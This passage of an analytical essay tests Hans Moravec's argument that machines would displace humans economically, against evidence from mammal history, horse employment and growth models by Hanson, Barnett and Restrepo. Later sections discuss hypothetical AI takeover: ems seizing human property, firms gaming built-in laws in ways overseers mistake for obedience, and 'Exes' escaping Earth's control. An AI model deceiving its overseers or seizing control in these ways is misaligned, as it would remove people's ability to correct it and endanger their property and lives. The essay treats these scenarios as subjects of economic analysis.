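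The squeeze therefore depends on companies reinvesting their earnings in expansion. Competition would favour such companies to some extent. If two companies both earn 20 per cent a year on their capital, and one reinvests everything while the other pays out half, the first will be almost fourteen times as large as the second after thirty years. But its shareholders will still own it, and they can ask for dividends later. In the passage Joy reprinted, Moravec did not mention shareholders, although he had relied on them in 1993. The argument needs to explain how the companies come to be free of human owners, because otherwise the high prices would ruin people without property but enrich the rest.

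### The mammals of South America

Moravec used the history of South American mammals to show that displacement is nearly certain, and quick, once a superior competitor arrives, though the economic argument does not depend on this example. In his account, South America was populated by marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined North and South America, placental mammals, whose young develop for longer in the womb, came down from the north. They had slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the marsupials.

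Moravec was right that the exchange was lopsided. Tseng, Kahn and colleagues (2026) report in *A 10-million-year biogeographic holding pen primed the Great American Biotic Interchange* that more than half of the roughly 217 genera (groups of closely related species) of land mammals now living in South America descend from North American founders. Only four living genera in North America have South American ancestors.

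The losers were not mainly marsupials, though. *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues, 2015) reports that South America's native mammals also included placentals such as sloths, armadillos, rodents and monkeys. The native animals most like deer were hoofed placentals. Many of the animals that disappeared therefore had the kind of body that Moravec thought superior. Opossums, which are marsupials, still live in South America and have spread north.

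Moravec also underestimated how long the exchange took. *Formation of the Isthmus of Panama* (2016), a review of geological, fossil and molecular evidence, dates the land bridge to around 2.8 million years ago and finds the case for a much older one inconclusive. Some animals had already crossed by then, perhaps on floating vegetation or from island to island. Tseng and colleagues used new fossils from Mexico and found that northern mammals gathered there from about 10 million years ago, with limited movement between the continents from 7 million years ago. The main waves came after the bridge formed, in four pulses that ended about 125,000 years ago. Even counting only from the bridge's formation, the exchange lasted more than 2.6 million years, roughly a thousand times as long as Moravec thought.

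The most direct test of his explanation comes from Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*. They used nearly 20,000 fossil records to compare four reasons why northern mammals might have ended up dominating the south:

- Northern mammals moved south at a higher rate than southern mammals moved north.
- The northern immigrants split into new genera faster once they had arrived.
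- Native southern mammals died out faster.
- The north had more genera to send.

Genera moved in both directions at about the same rate. During the Pleistocene, when the exchange peaked, there were 0.65 crossings per genus per million years going south and 0.60 going north, a difference well within the margin of error. Immigrants in the south also did not produce new genera significantly faster than immigrants in the north. Extinction made the difference. In the Pliocene, from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, native genera died out at a rate of 0.32 per million years in South America and 0.18 in North America. Between the late Miocene, the period just before, and the Pliocene, the number of native genera fell by 52 per cent in the south and 25 per cent in the north. This left fewer southern genera that could move north.

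Most of the Pliocene was over before the bridge was complete, so immigrants crossing it can't have caused all of these extinctions. Carrillo and colleagues mention a cooler, drier climate and a meteorite that struck the Argentine Pampas about 3.3 million years ago as possible causes. For the native hoofed mammals, they consider predation more plausible than competition, because those animals had not evolved alongside placental carnivores. If they are right, this is an odd precedent for displacement without attack, since the northern carnivores would have eaten the southern grazers.

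Moravec's marsupial tigers are a better test of competition, because the newcomers hunted the same kind of prey. The tigers were probably sparassodonts, a group of extinct marsupial relatives that included fox-like and sabre-toothed hunters. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, estimated how fast sparassodont species appeared and died out. Extinctions began to outnumber new species about 17 million years ago, some 8 million years before the earliest date for the arrival of placental carnivores. The last known sparassodonts lived about 3 million years ago, slightly before the bridge was complete. Tarquini and colleagues compared these rates with changes in climate, sea level, the height of the Andes, and the variety of prey and of rival predators. They found links with most of these factors but none with rival predators.

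Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, asked more narrowly whether the last large sparassodont, the sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*, lived in the same climates as the northern sabre-toothed cats. Its climate range overlapped little with that of one cat species and more with that of another, but the second cat has left no known fossils in Argentina, where all the *Thylacosmilus* fossils come from. This is weak evidence against competition, because a sample of only twenty *Thylacosmilus* records could easily have missed a place where the two animals met. The long decline that Tarquini and colleagues found is a stronger reason to doubt that the cats drove *Thylacosmilus* out.

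Competition may still have played a part. Tseng and colleagues think the northern mammals probably were more adaptable, though they also find high extinction among southern natives before the main exchange and say some native groups recovered for a time between 5 and 4 million years ago. The Natural History Museum of Los Angeles County, where Tseng is a research associate, tells the public the older story in *10-million-year-long Mammal Layover in Mexico Primed the Pump*, in which northern competitors push many southern species to extinction. Carrillo told Azar (2020) that the idea of less competitive southern mammals was an oversimplification. In *The puzzling history of South American mammals*, he called the reason for their disappearance an open question.

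Moravec's example therefore doesn't support his rule. If "superior" just means "the one that survived", the rule is also true by definition and can't be used to predict which side will win. To make a prediction, Moravec needed a measure of superiority that didn't depend on the outcome. In the auction, that measure is how much each bidder can earn from the same land and energy.

### Workers and horses

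In 1982, the economist and Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief wrote that machines had long been displacing human muscle and that computers were now taking over the functions of the nervous system, in services as well as in factories (reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2016). He saw reasons to believe that labour would not remain the principal factor of production. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) compared labour's decline with that of farm horses, whose role shrank until tractors replaced them. In the version reprinted on another blog, Fabius Maximus (2015), he added that a machine could in principle replace any worker who performs a task by following specific instructions.

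Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of horses and mules in America grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways and the telegraph were taking over some of their work. By 1960 there were only 3 million horses. A farmer keeps a working horse while its work is worth more than its feed and stabling, and once tractors could do the work for less, farmers had little reason to breed replacements. The horses' decline is much closer to what Moravec had in mind than the example of the mammals is, and it took decades rather than millions of years.

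The sixty years of growth before the fall are more worrying for human workers than the fall itself. An observer in 1900 could have said that machines had not caused lasting mass unemployment among horses, as people often say now about humans. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum post, explains that horses kept finding new tasks as long as each machine replaced them in only some of their old ones. The internal combustion engine was a general substitute, and demand for horses collapsed. As late as 1915, a tractor sales booklet told farmers they would always need some horses for the light jobs.

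Productivity figures would not have been much of a warning either. Leontief (1979) had already used horses and tractors to criticise the usual measure of labour productivity, which divides total output by the number of workers. If tractors cut a farm's horses from ten to one and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises tenfold, even if the farmer is about to sell the last horse.

But horses owned nothing. If they had owned the farms, they could have bought tractors or rented the land to tractor owners, and lived well without working. Many people do own land, houses or shares, and Moravec wrote in 1993 that the American public already held most of the country's capital indirectly, through pension funds. Horses also could not vote to tax the tractors, and their owners decided how many foals there would be, whereas people decide for themselves how many children to have. Less demand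 for human work would not automatically reduce the human population, but it could leave many people without an income.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that humans, as a deeply social species, may go on wanting other humans for some kinds of work. People may prefer a human nurse or musician even when a machine is cheaper and just as good, whereas hardly anyone cared whether a horse or a tractor pulled the plough. By Moravec's argument about circulating money, however, this preference helps people without property only if people with property share it. Musicians can't make a living by playing only for each other, so somebody in the audience has to own something that brings in money from the machine economy.

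Leontief's comparison therefore fits people who live entirely by selling their labour much better than it fits owners. It also shows that the auction may have understated the worker's losses, since it held her wage at 3,000 while everything around her changed. The engine made horses' work less valuable and also made them compete with other uses of the land that fed them. Whether human wages would fall in the same way depends on how completely machines can replace human work and on what people can still earn from the tasks where the machines' advantage is smallest.

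## Does an economic growth model support the argument?

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Robin Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers, supports two parts of the displacement argument. In the model, machine minds multiply much faster than people, and human wages eventually fall about as fast as the price of computers. But people who own machines get richer as this happens, so the model doesn't show that humans would end up poor. The paper is a revision of *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, which Hanson announced in September 1998 to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform human life.

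### Machines as extra workers

Hanson started from a standard equation for an economy's output, *Y*:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵅ *K*ᵝ *M*ᵞ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. Because the inputs are multiplied together, more of one makes the others more valuable. Ordinary computers are therefore complements to human labour, and adding more of them raises wages.

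Hanson then split labour into two parts, *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a person. Because he added *H* and *U* instead of multiplying them, a machine worker in his model is a perfect substitute for a human one.

Whether anyone builds such machines depends on their price, *P*. Somebody who buys a machine gives up the interest on the money and also loses value as new machines get cheaper. To be worth buying, the machine has to earn this much each year:

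(interest rate + rate at which *P* falls) × *P*

Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, which is a rate of about 35 per cent a year. A machine worker that costs 100,000 dollars must earn about 40,000 a year to cover interest and its loss in value, so nobody will buy one while people do the same job for 30,000. Until machine workers are cheap enough to compete, human wages are a fixed share of output per person and rise as the economy grows. After that, investors keep buying machines until they earn just enough to cover their cost. People doing the same work can't earn more than the machines do, so their wages fall with the price of computers.

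When growth is steady, output grows at the rate

(growth of *A* + α × growth of *H* + γ × rate at which *P* falls) / (1 − β − γ).

When machines take over human work, labour's exponent, α, is added to computers' exponent, γ, and α becomes 0. Hanson chose figures that he considered conservative. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with the population growing by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improving by 1 per cent a year and computer prices halving every two years. With these figures, output growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year when machines take over. The worker numbers in this table follow from the same equations.

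| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | doubles in 16 years | doubles in 18 months |
| Workers, human and machine | double in 46 years | double in 10 months |
| Wages | double in 25 years | halve in 2 years |

In Hanson's model, wages fall while the economy booms because the number of workers grows even faster than output. Thomas Malthus similarly argued in 1798 that human population growth would keep pushing living standards down to subsistence. Raising more human workers takes decades, but Hanson assumed that factories could make machine workers as fast as anyone wanted them.

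The model assumes that machines are available instantly and never wear out, and small changes to it can greatly change its growth figures. In one variation, where technology improves as firms gain experience, moving less than one percentage point of the exponents from humans to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Moving a full point makes growth accelerate without limit.

Hanson had been more cautious a few months earlier. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that a single new technology was unlikely to speed up the whole economy quickly, because production needs many inputs and the slowest to improve holds back the rest. Even nearly free electricity would have little effect at first, since most of its price comes from transporting it. He expected many technologies combined to produce very fast growth in about a century and a half. Machine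 workers would matter more than cheap electricity, because almost everything requires labour, but they would still need materials, sites and permits.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, pressed this objection after Hanson published *The Age of Em* (2016). The book's machine workers are "ems", computer simulations of particular human brains, and their economy doubles every month or faster. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that something as simple as zoning could prevent such growth, and that even if ems existed, putting its odds at one in a million would be generous. Hanson answered that people could have made the same argument against the earlier jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

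Caplan's objection weakens the wage result much less. In the model, the wage depends on what a machine worker has to earn, which depends on its price and the interest rate. If machine workers became cheap, they would undercut people even in an economy that grew by only 5 per cent a year.

### Why wages rise before they fall

In the simple version of the model, machine workers suddenly become able to do any job. Hanson's second version is more realistic. It ranks all jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. If the human advantage in a job is 3, one person does the work of three computers. Computers take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and people keep the rest. At the border between them, a job costs the same either way, so

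human wage = human advantage at the border × earnings of a computer.

As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, leaving people only those where their advantage over computers is larger. This larger advantage raises people's wages, but the falling earnings of computers lower them. Each job still complements all the others, so when a computer takes over one job, the remaining human jobs become more valuable.

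The first effect is stronger at the beginning. In this model, total wages are proportional to output multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. If computers go from doing 5 per cent of jobs to 10 per cent, the human share falls from 95 to 90 per cent, and a rise of less than 6 per cent in output per person is enough to make up for it. If computers go from 90 to 95 per cent, the human share falls by half, and output per person has to double. Wages could therefore collapse in this model even after rising for two centuries as machines improved.

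The middle of the transition could be quick. Hanson supposed that the human advantage was three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, computers would go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three-quarters in four years. Computer prices would fall to a quarter of their starting level while the human advantage at the border between computer and human jobs tripled, so wages would fall by about a quarter. Output per person would more than double.

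Wages in the long run depend on the last few jobs to be automated. They eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if the human advantage over machines has an upper limit, but they can rise for ever if that advantage grows quickly enough as machines approach the last job. Hanson also considered jobs that only people can do because customers want a human, perhaps for status. If such jobs kept a fifth of labour's original exponent in the production function, growth would slow only moderately, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would rise with output instead of falling. This result requires that people with money want human service.

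### A ceiling that halves every two years

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a worker's job for 20 dollars, and this price halves every two years. An employer who is indifferent between the worker and the machine will pay the worker no more than the machine costs. The ceiling on the hourly wage therefore falls to 10 dollars after two years, 5 after four and 2.50 after six. It drops below 2 dollars after about six years and eight months.

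A worker who earns 15 dollars would be unaffected for the first ten months. After that, her pay would have to fall by about 29 per cent a year for her to keep the job. If she worked three times as fast as the machine, the ceiling on her pay would start at 60 dollars, but it would reach 2 dollars only about three years later.

The ceiling applies only if employers can get as many machines as they want at that price. Hanson disagreed about this with the economist Russ Roberts, who had interviewed him for a podcast. In the Overcoming Bias post *Roberts On Robots*, Hanson compared cheap robots to trillions of immigrants waiting offshore and willing to work for a dollar an hour. He argued that wages would fall to a dollar if a country let in as many as employers wanted. Roberts objected that workers with complementary skills would earn more. Under Hanson's own ranking of jobs, Roberts is right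 as long as people keep jobs that machines do badly.

In Hanson's model, cheaper goods wouldn't make up for lower wages, because the model measures wages in units of general output and so already accounts for falling prices.

### Who owns the machines?

The day after Hanson announced his paper, a list member named Joe Jenkins asked why Hanson had assumed that the machines were slaves, and how the results would change if they owned themselves and kept their wages. Hanson (1998) replied that he had made no such assumption and that his results were the same whether or not the machines were slaves. Jenkins also doubted that minds would agree to thousands of copies of themselves. Hanson accepted that politics might intervene but wanted first to work out what would happen if it didn't.

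Another member, Michael Lorrey (1998), disagreed about slavery. He argued that if people owned the machines and kept what the machines earned, humanity as a whole would be as wealthy as an aristocracy. He thought this arrangement was better, at least for machines well below human intelligence.

Hanson and Lorrey were talking about different results. Hanson's equations for growth and wages depend on what a machine produces, which is the same whoever receives the money. In his paper, the buyer of a machine recovers the cost either by owning it or by lending it the price and collecting repayments from its wages. Lorrey was talking about income, which depends entirely on ownership. Hanson agrees with him that people could become much richer if they kept a constant share of capital. On the paper's calibrated figures, their average income would double about every 19 months, although somebody who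 owned nothing would get none of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, raised a different objection on the list, that growth this fast would probably bring immensely destructive wars. Hanson answered that a prediction of war did not contradict a prediction about wages. He was right, but a war could destroy the property that was supposed to keep people rich.

Caplan and Hanson largely agreed about wages and property by 2011. In an Econlib post that year, Caplan wrote that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, because intelligent machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. Humans would still live well from their land, capital and robots. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist known for his optimism about population and resources. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case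 For Socialism* pointed out that the slogan described plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which was Karl Marx's forecast. The correction is fair, because a person who lives on wages would be in the same position as the robots.

Caplan and Hanson debated the subject in New York on 17 October 2016. The Soho Forum (2016) set the resolution: "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages." Hanson argued for it and Caplan against. According to Caplan's account on Econlib, much of the argument was about the meaning of "dominate". Hanson used it to mean being the most important part of something, and accepted that tractors already dominate agriculture. Caplan thought domination required control. He had written earlier that robots would dominate people no more than a company's employees dominate its shareholders.

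The comparison with shareholders works only while the machines respect property. Ems would think so fast that they might experience thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a single human year would be about 40 per cent, which implies roughly a hundred generations in that year. Hanson called human survival a "reasonable hope", because ems might rely on the same laws and financial systems as people and so be reluctant to undermine them. Caplan reported that Hanson gave a 30 per cent chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation, but Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

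Hanson's growth model can't settle the part of the debate about conquest. *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (Skenazy, 2016) describes how Caplan and Hanson disagreed about which minds employers would copy. Caplan expected employers to choose docile workers, much as breeders chose friendly dogs. Hanson expected them to choose the most brilliant, who might also be ruthless. Equal numbers of audience members changed their minds in each direction.

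### The reply from comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or 20 meals in an hour, and a worker can produce one design or four meals. For each meal it cooks, the machine gives up five designs, while the worker gives up only a quarter of a design. If the worker cooks and the machine designs, they can trade meals for designs at a rate that leaves both better off. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a common version of this argument in which people are to the machines what ants are to people. Even such weak trading partners could be useful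 to a superintelligent machine, because its time would still have other uses.

The argument shows that people would have something to sell, but not how much they would be paid for it. If machines are plentiful enough that some also cook, the worker's hour is worth a fifth of a machine's hour. She earns 4 dollars an hour when a machine-hour costs 20 dollars, and 40 cents when it costs 2 dollars. The price of a meal also falls, from a dollar to 10 cents, so an hour's pay still buys four meals. If cooking required only her time, better machines could not leave her with less to eat, because she could always cook for herself.

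But meals also require farmland. Suppose she needs two meals for every hour she works. If rent takes one of the four meals she produces, she has three left and can live. If machine industries push the rent up to three meals, she has one left and her wage no longer keeps her alive, even though she is still relatively better at cooking than at designing and trade benefits both sides.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI, makes this the centre of his argument. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, including physical ones. His version of the production function adds land, *W*:

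*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

With *a* at 0.6, *b* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.1, wages would fall by 94 per cent if AGI multiplied the number of workers by a thousand while capital and technology stayed the same. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would fall only by half, because land would be the only input that had not grown. Doubling *A*, the level of technology, would then return wages to their original level.

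Barnett thinks technology could keep up with the growing workforce for many years, since AGI would also do research, but he doubts it could do so for ever. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more workers mean lower wages, as in farming societies before the Industrial Revolution. In those societies, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died and workers became scarce. Machines might need less energy than humans, so the workforce could keep growing long after people could no longer live on their wages.

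He puts the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These figures are guesses rather than results from his equations, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer human workers. He also stresses that the figures cover only wages, and that people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

### Wages in an economy that runs on compute

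In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages from similar assumptions. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute will grow without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He suggests that bottleneck work may include energy production, logistics and science, and that supplementary work may include hospitality and the arts.

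In the long run, computers do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them. Restrepo uses this to explain why comparative advantage doesn't reserve essential jobs for people. If only humans did some essential task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the economy. Using compute on that task would then be worthwhile even if computers did it very inefficiently.

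A worker is then worth the compute she saves. If replacing a nurse takes compute that could otherwise produce $50,000 of output a year, an employer will pay a nurse up to that amount. People may keep some supplementary jobs entirely to themselves, but those jobs pay less than automating them would cost. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's finding as a sign that most human work isn't important enough to automate. Leaving that work to people may save jobs without raising pay, because in the model it stays human when so many people are already available to do it that automation isn't worthwhile.

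Total wages therefore stop growing while output keeps growing with compute, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, and that total compute might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains together perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, so the world's total computing capacity would have to double between 16 and 23 times to match them. If compute reached 10⁵⁴, people would supply less than one part in 10²⁵ of the total.

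Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people do now, they would produce as much as they did before. If the AGI economy paid them less than that, their leaving would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. This argument applies to workers as a group, and an individual worker's wage still drops if machines suddenly become able to do the last task reserved for her skill.

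Restrepo acknowledges that the zone would also need land, energy and buildings. If the AGI economy uses them too, the argument no longer guarantees workers' wages. He expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents together would still rise, and people would receive the rents because they own the land. Barnett expects the scarcity of land to drive wages down eventually. Hanson's workers also have to compete for other inputs, because machine workers use the same factories and roads. Restrepo and the two pessimists therefore disagree mainly about what workers need besides their own time.

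Other economists dispute Restrepo's premise that computers will eventually be able to do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies Moravec's observation that tasks easy for people, such as handling objects, can be very hard for machines. If there is even one essential physical task that no amount of compute can automate, human labour remains necessary. Under Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, the value of that task and the pay of the people who did it would rise without limit as output grew. If the task can be automated but requires a very large amount of compute, human labour is needed only while compute is limited. Moravec expected universal robots to overcome the difficulty he had described, so he would not have relied on this exception.

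*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies a different bottleneck, the cost of having people check what machines do. Companies that expand machine labour without enough checking produce "counterfeit utility", output that appears valuable but damages the economy. Careful human checkers could therefore be well paid. But the need for checkers protects far fewer people than an essential manual task would, and only while machines can't check reliably.

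Machines that only partly substitute for workers can lower labour's share of income without lowering wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can switch between workers and AI. When the elasticity is above 1, more AI reduces labour's share, but wages fall only when it is above about 3.03, given the model's other settings. In the baseline case, where the elasticity works out at 2, a 10 per cent increase in AI capital cuts labour's share by about 1 per cent while real wages rise. Hanson's wage collapse depends on an infinite elasticity, the extreme end of the range, because each of his machine workers replaces exactly one person. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), which also varies this elasticity, finds that wages may collapse once AGI capital dominates the economy.

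Wages also depend on the speed of automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, divides human work into tasks of differing complexity and models machines taking over increasingly complex ones. Automation pushes wages down, but the accumulation of capital pushes them up by making the remaining human tasks more productive. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse.

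Workers who lose their jobs to machines might find work making them. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), all the workers whom AI can replace move into producing it, while the others continue to do work that complements it. But the displacement argument assumes complete closure, meaning that machines can also build themselves, and the new jobs would last only until then.

People could lose their wage advantage even while they were still better at the tasks themselves. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which this happens because AI becomes better at coordinating large organisations. Small human firms survive at first, and even a small employer can keep wages up by competing for staff. Once AI workers coordinate well enough, their output per worker keeps increasing with the size of the firm, while adding people makes a large firm harder to coordinate. Large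 AI firms then undercut the human employers and drive them out of business. Wages fall to whatever people could get without those jobs, which for somebody without property may be only what a government provides.

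## Could taxes, votes and laws have kept humans in charge?

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec proposed that people live on taxes from robot companies, keep the vote to themselves and write the law into the machines' motives. He thought this would make humans rich and idle by about 2050. He did not expect this arrangement to last, because he would also have let machines and former humans leave Earth, where they could grow without paying its taxes or obeying its laws.

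### A pension from birth

Moravec took the industrial revolution as his precedent. Factories enriched their owners and put home workers out of business, and the benefits spread through shorter working hours only after a political struggle. Unions did this by sharing the work among more people, he told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He thought this would not work with robots, because the working day would have to shrink almost to nothing to keep everyone employed. Redistribution was the only answer he could see, despite what he called his "free-market reflexes".

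In the early 1980s James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested a form of redistribution in which every citizen would be given stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live on the income, and anyone who squandered the stock could work for somebody else.

Moravec thought the United States could reach a similar result through Social Security, its public pension system. The system was supposed to save workers' wages for their own retirement, but in practice it paid retirees out of current workers' wages. He expected that workers would soon be too few to support the large generation born after the Second World War, so the government would have to add money from general taxes. Taxes on robot companies could supply a growing share of that money. Voters could then lower the retirement age as robots took over jobs, until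 it reached birth. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

Under Albus's plan, citizens would own property that a later government could take only by confiscation, but they could sell it and leave their children with nothing. People could not squander a lifelong pension in advance, but voters would have to keep defending it. Moravec accepted this, and wrote that voters' main job in the twenty-first century would be protecting their retirement benefits.

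The pension would also restore the flow of money that stops when robots replace the last worker. Suppose the companies pay 100 in tax, the government pays it out in pensions, and the pensioners spend it all on the companies' goods. The companies as a group get their 100 back, so, leaving shareholders aside, they have given humanity the goods for nothing. Each company still competes for customers because it needs their money to pay its own tax. A company that escaped the tax but kept selling to pensioners would do better than its rivals, and one that traded only with other machines would not need pensioners.

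### Countries bidding for factories

A company without human workers can move almost anywhere. Moravec saw this as an opportunity for poor countries, which could attract robot industries by offering sites, raw materials and lower taxes, without first training a workforce.

Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 million a year in a country that taxes it at 40 per cent. A second country offers 20 per cent, and moving would cost the equivalent of 5 million a year. The company gains 15 million a year by leaving. The first country can keep it by cutting its rate to just under 25 per cent, but then the second can cut again. Since the company employs nobody, tax is the main benefit it brings, and both countries can keep cutting their rates until the tax barely covers the cost of having the company there.

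Moravec noticed the problem but saw it as a useful limit on taxes. He expected large countries to matter less and people to live in smaller communities he called tribes. He thought tribes that taxed too heavily would drive companies away and learn "modesty of expectation". In the example, however, even a country with moderate taxes loses the company if a neighbour taxes less. With more tribes competing for companies, taxes would probably fall further.

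He was less relaxed about this in the interview, where he told Blair that the plan needed "a little bit of human collusion", in the form of international rules making a robot company pay taxes to the people of whatever country it settled in. He mentioned the United Nations and the World Bank as models. A worldwide minimum rate would stop the bidding if every country enforced it.

Governments could also tax land and minerals, which can't move. If robot firms would pay nearly 10,000 a year for a plot, a tax could take most of that rent from the landowner without making the plot less productive. The revenue would then fund pensions for landless people, who had been priced out because scarce land drove up rents. But this works only while companies need sites on Earth.

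### Laws inside the machines

Moravec saw no reason to give robots the vote, which he called one of the very few advantages humans would keep. He had few qualms about holding even superior minds in what he called bondage. He argued that enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination, but that engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving, much as evolution produced the worker castes of social insects.

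Robot companies would have some legal rights. Companies can already own property and make contracts, but they have no right to life, and a court can fine or dissolve one even if it has no human staff to imprison. Moravec also wanted to control the companies' motives. He imagined a company's mind as a powerful planner joined to much simpler modules that mark outcomes as good or bad. Voters would require those modules to contain all of corporate law, including human rights and rules against monopoly, so that the company would have no desire to cheat.

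He also planned for failures. "Police" clauses in the built-in law would make lawful companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing to deal with it or by force. Companies that grew too large would have to split into competitors. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people, so that nobody could buy the means to do serious harm.

The built-in laws would work only if people found mistakes in time. Moravec expected the companies to find "creative interpretations" of the rules, and thought the laws would need a period of tuning. But voters can correct only the misreadings they notice, and a company that reasons better than they do may find one that they mistake for obedience.

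The police clauses would work best against faults that are rare and unrelated. Suppose there are 1,000 equally strong companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault. If the faults arise separately, about 10 companies would become outlaws and about 990 would be left to police them. If every company runs the same core law and that core has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 would become outlaws, with none left to police them. Splitting large companies would not reduce this risk, because the pieces would inherit the same core.

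### The Exes

Moravec also considered people who wanted to become machines. He thought that a human transformed into a robot could be very dangerous, since the built-in laws would not bind such a person, but that a ban would drive people to transform themselves in secret. His compromise would let people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there. Voters might also let them leave behind a copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying.

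Companies would go into space to avoid Earth's high taxes on large or dangerous facilities while running the big research projects they needed to keep up with competitors. A small "seed" sent to an asteroid could use local materials to grow into a research station, much like the factory that NASA's summer study had planned for the Moon. The station would radio its designs to Earth and receive reports on what customers wanted.

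As long as the parent company sold to humans and paid tax, its division in space would still have interests on Earth. If the parent failed, the division would operate independently. In a 1995 *Wired* interview by Charles Platt (excerpted in Elon University's database of predictions), Moravec said the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

Moravec called both these orphaned divisions and the former humans Exes. The former companies would start with a compulsory law, which the former humans would not have, but they would rarely meet the situations it covered and could redesign themselves without voters' approval. All Exes would compete for space, materials and energy, and one that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten" by another, which would use its materials and useful ideas. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who waited too long on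 Earth before joining the Exes.

He expected that Exes would usually settle conflicts by compromise or merger and would not be constantly at war. He told Platt that fighting wastes energy and leaves pieces for a third party to eat. He also expected honesty to be an advantage, because minds that lived forever and remembered billions of others could avoid cheats.

But nobody would choose the rules of this society to suit people on Earth. Moravec imagined that each Ex would often change its detailed design but very rarely its basic principles, or constitution. Accidents, long study and borrowing would occasionally produce a new constitution. Constitutions would evolve by natural selection, as those that worked better spread and the others died out. A concern for human pensioners would last only if it helped the Exes that had it, or at least did them little harm.

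Moravec suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence. Whether this would work depends on growth rates, and he expected space to develop faster than Earth's "tame" economy. Suppose the Exes begin with a thousandth of Earth's industrial capacity and double it every year, while Earth's taxed and regulated industry doubles every ten years. The Exes would catch up in about eleven years. The high taxes and size limits that protect people from companies on Earth would also hold back the companies that defend the planet. Voters would also have helped to finance their rivals by paying former humans to leave.

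The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of Moravec's later book *Robot*, describes companies that people own "only nominally" and reports that humans might end up like pets or the animals in a nature preserve. If so, Albus's shares would protect people no better than Moravec's pension.

### A law that robots need for themselves

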